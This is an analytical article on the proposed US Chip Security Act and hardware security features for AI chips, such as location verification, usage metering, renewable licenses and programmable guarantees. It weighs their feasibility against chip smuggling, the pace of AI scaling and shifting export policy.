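The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who cosponsored the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". His account comes from an MIT Technology Review interview summarized in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

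Foster wants the act to pass and acknowledged that Nvidia never put this in writing. The company did not respond to requests for comment. But other evidence supports him. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns for the act, quotes Nvidia as saying that location software is "technically feasible to develop". In 2025, Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported that independent experts agreed with Foster that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips. Less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for some customers.

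The association's claim is more defensible if it refers to every covered chip from every manufacturer. Nvidia's ability to add software to its own recent chips doesn't mean that other companies could do the same by a legal deadline. Trade groups also want the technology validated at global scale before any law requires it. The Center for AI Safety calls this a "Catch-22", because the same groups oppose the deployment that would provide the validation. Introducing the technology gradually, starting with large data centers in countries where smugglers operate, would address both complaints.

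Nvidia also disputes that there is much smuggling to prevent. It told MIT Technology Review in October that the diversion found by authorities and the press was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate that smugglers supplied about a third of China's AI computing power, though Nvidia was speaking only of detected cases.

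### What the Chip Security Act would require

The act, which Congress may soon pass as part of the annual defense bill, would cover advanced AI chips and computers that contain them (export categories 3A090 and 4A090). Before exporting one of these products, a company would need a security mechanism for verifying the product's location. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says this could involve periodic check-ins with a server, software that authenticates the chip, or an export certificate. Companies would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use.

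The act would let companies choose any feasible and appropriate method, including software, firmware, hardware or on-site inspections. This flexibility helps data centers that stay offline, but companies may choose the weakest acceptable method, such as a signed statement. CSET's recommendation that BIS accept any method that meets its four criteria would rule out signed statements, because only inspections and location checks currently meet those criteria.

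Chipmakers would do the checking instead of the government, which makes the act cheaper for BIS but leaves much of the enforcement to companies that profit from the sales. BIS would have to report to Congress on how well the mechanisms worked.

The act would let companies locate chips but not disable them, Infobae reports. If a location check found an H100 in Shenzhen, American officials could investigate the exporter and refuse it further licenses, but the H100 would keep working. The act would therefore mainly prevent later diversions by the same network. A smuggler who expected to make only one large delivery might accept the risk of detection.

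A chip's location also reveals little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Location checks are therefore not enough on their own, but smuggling and remote access are separate ways to get the same computing power, and a check that stops only smuggling can still be worthwhile.

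The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced, gave chip owners a reason to adopt location checks voluntarily. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that BIS made one kind of authorization under the rule depend on the applicant's ability to show that its chips had not left the country, and named signal delay as a possible method. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China, which is easier than establishing exactly where it is.

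### Counting what a chip computes

BIS would need information about chip usage to enforce its remote-access rule without relying on data centers' own claims. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Programs can also use records of power consumption and network traffic to guess what kind of work the chips are doing. Ansari cites a test in which such a program identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. However, researchers have not systematically tested these programs on customers who disguise their work, and one provider's records do not show what a customer does elsewhere.

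Usage meters on the chips could provide a more direct count. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and traffic to other chips. Engineers designed them to find faults and improve performance, not to give reliable evidence about an owner who might want to mislead. A trustworthy meter would need new hardware. Ansari found no working prototype and cites an estimate that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop such features.

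A meter on one chip would also reveal little about a large training run. Nearly 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would take a month to do 10²⁶ operations. A regulator would have to add up readings from many chips and know which of them had worked on the same model. Inference would add to the totals too, so the regulator would need a way to tell it apart from training.

Some recent chips can certify what software they are running, using a protected area that even the chip's owner cannot see into. A data center could use these certificates to show that it had run a particular program, without revealing its customer's data. In the studies Ansari reviewed, this protection did not yet extend to jobs that ran across several GPUs, so it could not cover the training of large models.

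### Licenses that expire

Renewable licenses would let the government act on what it learned. A regulator would send each chip a digitally signed license for a set period or amount of computing. The chip would check the signature with a key built into its circuits and slow down or stop when the license ran out. A smuggled chip would lose most of its value even if nobody found it.

In one scheme Ansari describes, an expired license would cut a chip to 1% of its normal performance. A smuggler would then need 100 unlicensed H100s to match the computing power of one licensed H100. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by paying, so the basic mechanism exists commercially. But Intel's customers normally obtain their processors legally and want updates and support, while a smuggler or a hostile government has much more reason to defeat the lock.

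The engineer James Petrie has designed a version that spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling part of its essential circuitry. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The added cost per chip could be small, but no chip on sale includes the blocks. Ansari cites an estimate that enough chips with such features would take four years to come into use, on top of the 18 months to four years for development. If development started now, these chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

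Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a license before they connect. In May 2025, he similarly proposed that BIS stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

A more limited proposal would let a chip communicate at full speed only with a fixed group of chips sold with it, and at less than one gigabyte a second with any others, compared with 900 for an H100's links. This would make large training runs harder without affecting small jobs. Ansari rates such chip-level limits as speculative and notes that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, but the limit would become less effective as methods for training across scattered sites improve.

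### The dispute over backdoors

In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways to access or control a device) in its H20 chip. The agency pointed to calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. It also claimed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

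Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement headed "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a built-in switch for turning a chip off remotely would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He also rejected the comparison with features for finding a lost phone, because owners choose to use those features and control them.

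The Chinese agency published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and Beijing had other reasons to discourage purchases, such as promoting Huawei. Nvidia had an equally strong interest in denying the charge. A foreign buyer can rarely inspect a chip's circuits and firmware well enough to tell whether it has a backdoor, so an American law requiring security features can make the accusation more believable even if the features are harmless.

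A location check is much less intrusive than a kill switch. It needs to reveal only that a particular chip answered within a certain time, not what the chip is computing. The Center for AI Safety points out that data center chips already report their temperature and power use. But location records could reveal where a company was expanding or where a government kept sensitive systems, so it matters who holds them and how precise they are. Often it would be enough to know whether the chip might be in China.

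Reber's distinction between optional and compulsory features also applies to Nvidia's current plans. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares location verification to Apple's Find My. But Reber said such features were acceptable because they were optional, and a foreign cloud company that has to install Fleet Intelligence to buy chips does not have that choice. Nvidia can still reply that the customer knows about the tool and that the tool does not let Nvidia control the chip.

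The security objection applies even if these features are built with good intentions. Skilled attackers may be able to defeat or misuse any of them. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2: Building an Attack Surface* (2026) takes its subtitle from the term for the points where an attacker might get in. It also complains that moving the Chip Security Act through the defense bill has inhibited debate. If a location check fails, the likely harm is a wrong or missing report. But a failure in a licensing system could stop a hospital's or an ally's computers, so licensing requires much stronger proof of security. Ansari argues that governments should aim for features that reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than expect to make tampering impossible.

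Industry executives also warn that tracking requirements would discourage exports and drive customers to Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. That may happen eventually, but Huawei cannot yet meet demand in China. Some buyers may benefit from tracking, though. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that owners who can show their chips have not moved could face less paperwork. The commercial effect would depend on whether BIS relaxed other requirements for buyers who accepted verification.

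### Programmable guarantees

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Engineers would seal the AI chip and a second processor, the guarantee processor, in a protective enclosure. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which would check the chip's work against a set of rules. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys or disable itself.

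The rules would be software, so governments could change them without replacing the chips. A guarantee processor could certify that a training run had stayed below a computing limit or had not used certain data, and it could block work that broke a rule. This would help export controls because the operator of a data center in Malaysia could prove things about how it used its chips that can't be learned from the chips' location or a count of their operations.

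Ansari reports that FlexHEG's designers were confident some version was feasible, but expected early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules could be. Strong physical protection could take several years to develop. Nobody has yet published how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip by handling all its traffic.

Foreign buyers would also have to trust the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect commercial security designs to be too weak, because chipmakers hurry to release products and buyers cannot easily judge how secure those products are. They suggest open designs that experts from several countries could review. If rival countries still distrusted each other, each side could build its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless the two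 processors agreed. They think this duplication might raise the added cost from 5% to 10% of the device's cost, which they consider tolerable.

A sound design would not be enough if a factory could secretly alter it. Aarne and Petrie propose cameras and foreign observers in the factories, independent tests of every guarantee processor, and detailed examination of about one finished device in a thousand. If someone slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the chance of examining at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Countries would have to agree to this oversight, which makes flexHEG better suited to a treaty than to an export rule that one government imposes on another.

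A treaty would also have to deal with chips that have no guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie propose keeping registers of factories, chips and data centers, and having intelligence agencies look for secret stockpiles. China already has many such chips, and Huawei adds more each year from factories that American design rules don't cover.

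## How scaling and policy limit what security features can achieve

Even if location verification on every exported American AI chip had stopped all smuggling since 2022, Chinese developers would have been only about two to five months further behind at the end of 2025, based on the lag formula and Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling. The real effect would probably have been smaller, because blocked buyers look for other sources. In the Institute for Security and Technology memo *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) warn that restricting one route to computing power can shift demand to another.

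### Chips made before the features

Security features that need new circuits can only go into chips made after the design is ready, and smugglers will not install software features. But older chips soon provide only a small share of total computing power if the world keeps adding new ones quickly. Suppose the computing power of all AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which sales have been growing. If every new chip has the feature and nobody retires an old one, the share of computing power without it after t years is 1 / 2.5^t.

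| Years after the feature is introduced | Share without it, 2.5-fold yearly growth | Share without it, 1.5-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 67% |
| 2 | 16% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 30% |
| 4 | 3% | 20% |

The old chips keep their computing power even as their share shrinks. China would still have the equivalent of the 2 million H100s it had at the end of 2025, and better methods would let it train more capable models on them each year. Dilution therefore helps a government that wants to stay ahead more than one that wants to keep a particular ability out of China's reach.

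Rapid growth also means that delaying a security feature leaves many more chips without it. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) gives development times for secure hardware ranging from 18 months to four years. At 2.5-fold yearly growth, the stock of chips without the feature would grow fourfold in 18 months and 39-fold in four years.

Aarne and Petrie want a census of chips that lack a guarantee processor, and hope owners could send some back for refitting. A few multinational companies own most of these chips and already keep export records, so a census could cover most of the stock, but it would be much less likely to include smuggled chips.

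### Smaller leaks and published models

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) concludes that controls meant to deny a particular dangerous ability must keep expanding, because developers need fewer and weaker chips to achieve it each year. The same reasoning applies to smuggling, since better training methods let developers do more with each smuggled chip.

If location checks had stopped 90% of the smuggling that Epoch estimates for 2025, about 48,000 H100-equivalents would still have reached China. That is more than the roughly 30,000 that Will DePue estimated for the five largest training runs in his study of Chinese models. Even if efficiency improves only threefold a year, in about two years 48,000 chips will be able to do work that now takes 480,000.

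A 90% cut would still do a lot of damage, partly because smugglers would struggle to gather the remaining chips in one place. Like Pilz and colleagues, Aarne and Petrie also expect the developers with the most compute to stay ahead, and they conclude that governing the moving frontier is enough. That conclusion fails where a fixed level of ability is dangerous and no good defense exists.

Security features can do even less about published models. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes. Eight H20s together have 768 gigabytes of memory, so a single server can run it. Adapting a published model also takes little compute. Ansari cites research finding that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. At 40% of their rated speed, 80 H100s could perform 1% of V3's training compute in about 12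 days. A location system that missed only one chip in a thousand could still miss that many.

Programmable guarantees could in principle keep a model's parameters from leaving a group of protected chips, but they would not help once a developer had published the parameters.

### What a chip is doing

A location check reveals nothing about what a chip is computing, which CNAS considers an advantage because customers want to protect their data and methods. But BIS's remote-access rule of November 2026 depends on who is using a chip, which a location check cannot show.

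Usage records could reveal a large computing job, but a customer can divide the job among several providers. Members of a working group convened by Tang and Tran's institute noted that if a job could be split across about ten clusters, the threshold for monitoring might have to be ten times lower. That would lower the November rule's threshold from 750 H100s to about 75. Many ordinary companies and university laboratories would then be monitored, and providers would have to compare customers' payments and patterns of use to find accounts that were working together.

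Ansari cites a calculation by the research organization RAND that a developer could in theory have disguised the training of BLOOM, an earlier language model, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations. The jobs would not need constant contact, since the sites that trained another model, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. A frontier run of 10²⁶ operations would need 10,000 jobs of that size, so this method is much more practical for small models than for leading ones.

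Even a complete record of a chip's calculations would not show how the owner meant to use the result. Aarne and Petrie give the example of searching a computer system for flaws, which is useful to both defenders and attackers. They therefore doubt that any device on a chip could simply block malicious use.

### Legal sales and unused evidence

The House committee's March version of the Chip Security Act, quoted by Rehman, would require mechanisms to verify whether a chip "has been illegally diverted to destinations of concern". An H200 that Nvidia sold to a Shenzhen company under a license would pass this check. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. If most were H200s, the approved chips had more computing power than all the chips that Epoch estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Beijing's import limits and Nvidia's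 later decision to stop shipping kept most of the approved chips out of China, which no security feature would have done.

Location checks could in theory enforce license conditions, such as the ban on military use, but early versions can place a chip only to within a few hundred miles, according to Tang and Tran. They could not show that a chip had moved from an internet company to a military laboratory in the same city. Tang and Tran also reported in February 2026 that Nvidia's location software appeared to work only on Blackwell-class chips, which Nvidia could not sell to China. It therefore appeared not to cover the H200, the best chip that Nvidia could sell there.

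Evidence of smuggling also has to reach officials who will act on it. Alerts from a location system would have gone to the same department that went at least nine months without adding a company to the Entity List. The alerts might have made inaction harder to defend, especially if Congress had seen them, but the department could still have chosen not to penalize anyone.

### Features take longer to build than many rules last

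US chip policy has rarely stayed the same for as long as companies would need to develop secure hardware features and deploy them widely.

| Rule or feature | Time in months |
|---|---|
| Block on H20 sales in 2025 | 3 |
| Rules that left the H20 free of a license requirement | 17 |
| Presumption of denial for H100-class chips bound for China | 39 |
| Deadline for the first mechanisms, March version of the Chip Security Act | up to 12 |
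| Deadline for enhanced mechanisms in the same version | up to about 48 |
| Development of secure hardware | 18 to 48 |
| Development and widespread use of secure hardware | 66 to 96 |

The third row is the best evidence that a policy can last. BIS kept H100-class chips under a presumption of denial for 39 months, from October 2022 until January 2026, through a change of president. But even the shortest estimate for developing secure hardware and bringing it into wide use is much longer than that. If chipmakers started now, these features would not be widespread until after the next presidential election, and possibly the one after that.

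The features that companies could introduce sooner are also easier to attack. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a firmware switch as the fastest option because it would use security hardware already on chips, but warns that a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it at a single weak point. Ansari quotes RAND's finding that the H100's existing protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

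Despite that weakness, an early feature might still hinder the construction of a large cluster, even if it failed to protect a few chips. Ansari thinks even a government laboratory would find it uneconomical to open and alter thousands of chips one by one. A software flaw that worked on every chip would remove the need to alter them individually.

### What a law would make permanent

A law would last longer than most agency rules, and Congress may soon pass three chip bills as part of the annual defense bill. The White House contributed wording on overseas data centers to the AI Overwatch Act, but as of November the administration had not endorsed any of the three bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

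A 1998 defense bill is a useful precedent. It put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles and fighter jets, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Congress did not let the president loosen that treatment until January 2013. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman who voted for the 1998 law argues that it led foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. They advertised them as "ITAR-free", after the initials of the American arms regulations. He opposes all three chip bills and chose an example that suits his case. Still, it shows that a law can outlast several administrations, along with any mistakes in it.

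The Chip Security Act would make it hard to abandon security mechanisms, but it would let Commerce largely decide how strong they are. Rehman notes that the 2025 version said Commerce "shall" require enhanced mechanisms it found appropriate, while the March 2026 version says it "may". An assessment of possible mechanisms comes first. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Huizenga's June proposal for the House defense bill, would have Commerce begin an assessment on the day the law took effect. An administration that disliked tracking could choose periodic inspections and announce them well in advance, giving a dishonest owner time to move chips back.

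BIS would also still decide which exports are legal. If it licensed Blackwell chips for China, a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion would not flag them. The AI Overwatch Act would prevent such licensing by banning Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months. CNAS's shortest estimate for developing secure hardware is also 18 months, so Congress would have to extend the ban before the hardware could help enforce it.

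### Buyers who choose other chips

American security features reach China only on the American chips that Chinese companies buy. In July 2026, Beijing was reportedly considering admitting at most 200,000 H200s. If it admitted that many, and Huawei shipped as many chips as Epoch expects in 2026, a location check on every H200 would cover less than a fifth of the combined computing power of the H200s and Huawei's chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall.

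Security features may lead Beijing to allow fewer American chips into China. Tang and Tran report that Chinese regulators have made some import approvals conditional on purchases of domestic chips, under a "70:30" ratio. In their view, closer monitoring gives a foreign government another counterintelligence reason to rely on its own chips. Each new security requirement can therefore shorten how long Chinese developers depend on American technology.

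Renewable licenses would provoke the most distrust. If the H20 had needed a renewable license in 2025, when the US government blocked new sales for three months, it could also have stopped the chips that Chinese companies were already using. American allies might worry about this too. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and advises governments to be careful about entrusting their security to AI systems they do not control.

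CNAS argues that only a few allied countries would have to cooperate to put security features on all of the most advanced chips, because those countries host the supply chain. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that nothing would stop a country with its own chip industry from leaving the features out.

For now, Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's, so security features on American chips could cover most of the world's computing power. The longer projects may finish too late to achieve this, because secure hardware features would not be widespread until 2032 at the earliest, and China could have its own replacements for ASML's machines by then. Ansari therefore recommends starting the research soon.

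### What verification can still add

Supporters of security features argue that the features could make controls narrower as well as stricter. CNAS points out that BIS restricts whole countries partly because it cannot tell where chips go after a sale. Rising efficiency makes these restrictions more burdensome every year, because they have to cover weaker chips and smaller orders. With reliable verification, BIS could approve a compliant data center in Malaysia without giving its neighbors the same access. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), predicts larger and faster shipments to American partners.

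rebuilding.tech proposed a way to reward buyers of secure chips under the AI Diffusion Rule. In riskier countries, BIS would have cut the rule's license-free allowance for ordinary chips and kept the original limit for chips with a "High Security" certificate. In October 2023, BIS itself had asked for ideas about exempting chips that could not be used to train large, dangerous models.

These rewards work only if chipmakers expect them to last. A company would have to spend 18 months or more developing a feature before it could claim an exemption, and BIS might have changed the rule by then. CNAS suggested in 2024 that the government commit in advance to opening export markets for chips with specified features. One possible reward was dropping the presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China. In January 2026, BIS dropped it for H200-class chips without requiring location verification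 or any other feature that works after delivery. Nvidia received part of the proposed reward without having to develop such a feature, so the government has less to offer next time.

The mismatch between development times and policy is easier to solve if the feature is not tied to one rule. CNAS notes that chipmakers could install security features now and governments could decide later whether to use them. Software updates could then change a limit, such as the number of chips allowed to communicate at high speed, without a new chip. This approach handles shifting policy well, but someone has to keep paying for an unused feature. Foreign buyers might also distrust an inactive control nearly as much as an active one.

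The usefulness of location data depends least on which policy the government adopts. In one case described by CNAS, a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company, installed them in a Malaysian data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Regular location checks would probably have shown that the chips had gone offline or moved soon after the inspection. CNAS judged in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smuggling was probably large enough to significantly undermine the controls, so there are probably many smuggled chips for such checks to detect.

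Tang and Tran's working group saw location data as a way to decide which cases to investigate first. The data would be useful for this under strict or loose rules, as long as some buyers or countries remained off limits. A later administration could also use old records to trace a smuggling network that its predecessor had ignored. But Rehman notes that the March version of the Chip Security Act would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user.

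Chatham House recommends combining compute thresholds with checks on cloud customers and limits on how people can use advanced models. All three together would be harder for a Chinese developer to get around than one alone. The combination would also cover some of what location checks miss, although governments would have to maintain several policies.

Different measures succeed under different conditions. In the table, "fast" scaling means that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, and "slow" scaling means that it grows about threefold. Policy is "stable" if the main limits on sales and rentals last longer than it takes to develop a measure and bring it into wide use.

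| Measure | Slow scaling, stable policy | Fast scaling, stable policy | Slow scaling, shifting policy | Fast scaling, shifting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Useful for most large sites | Useful, but inspectors struggle to keep up with new sites | Useful for whatever remains restricted; quick to start or stop | Useful mainly at the largest sites |
| Location verification | Effective against smuggling, though many older chips stay outside it | Soon covers most American chips, but small leaks matter sooner | Records stay useful if rules tighten again; no effect on legal sales | Quick enough to help against large-scale smuggling; no effect on legal sales |
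| Usage metering on the chip | Could support rental limits for years | Works if regulators keep lowering the threshold | May arrive after the rental rule has changed | Likely to be outdated on arrival unless software can adjust it |
| Renewable operating licenses | Strong control over new American chips | Soon covers most American chips; older ones can still run published models | Fear of sudden shutdowns drives buyers to other suppliers | May arrive too late, and buyers distrust it |
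| Programmable guarantees | Best chance of success, especially under a treaty | Software can update the rules, but governments must keep agreeing on new limits | Hard to keep support through years of development | Least likely to be ready in time |
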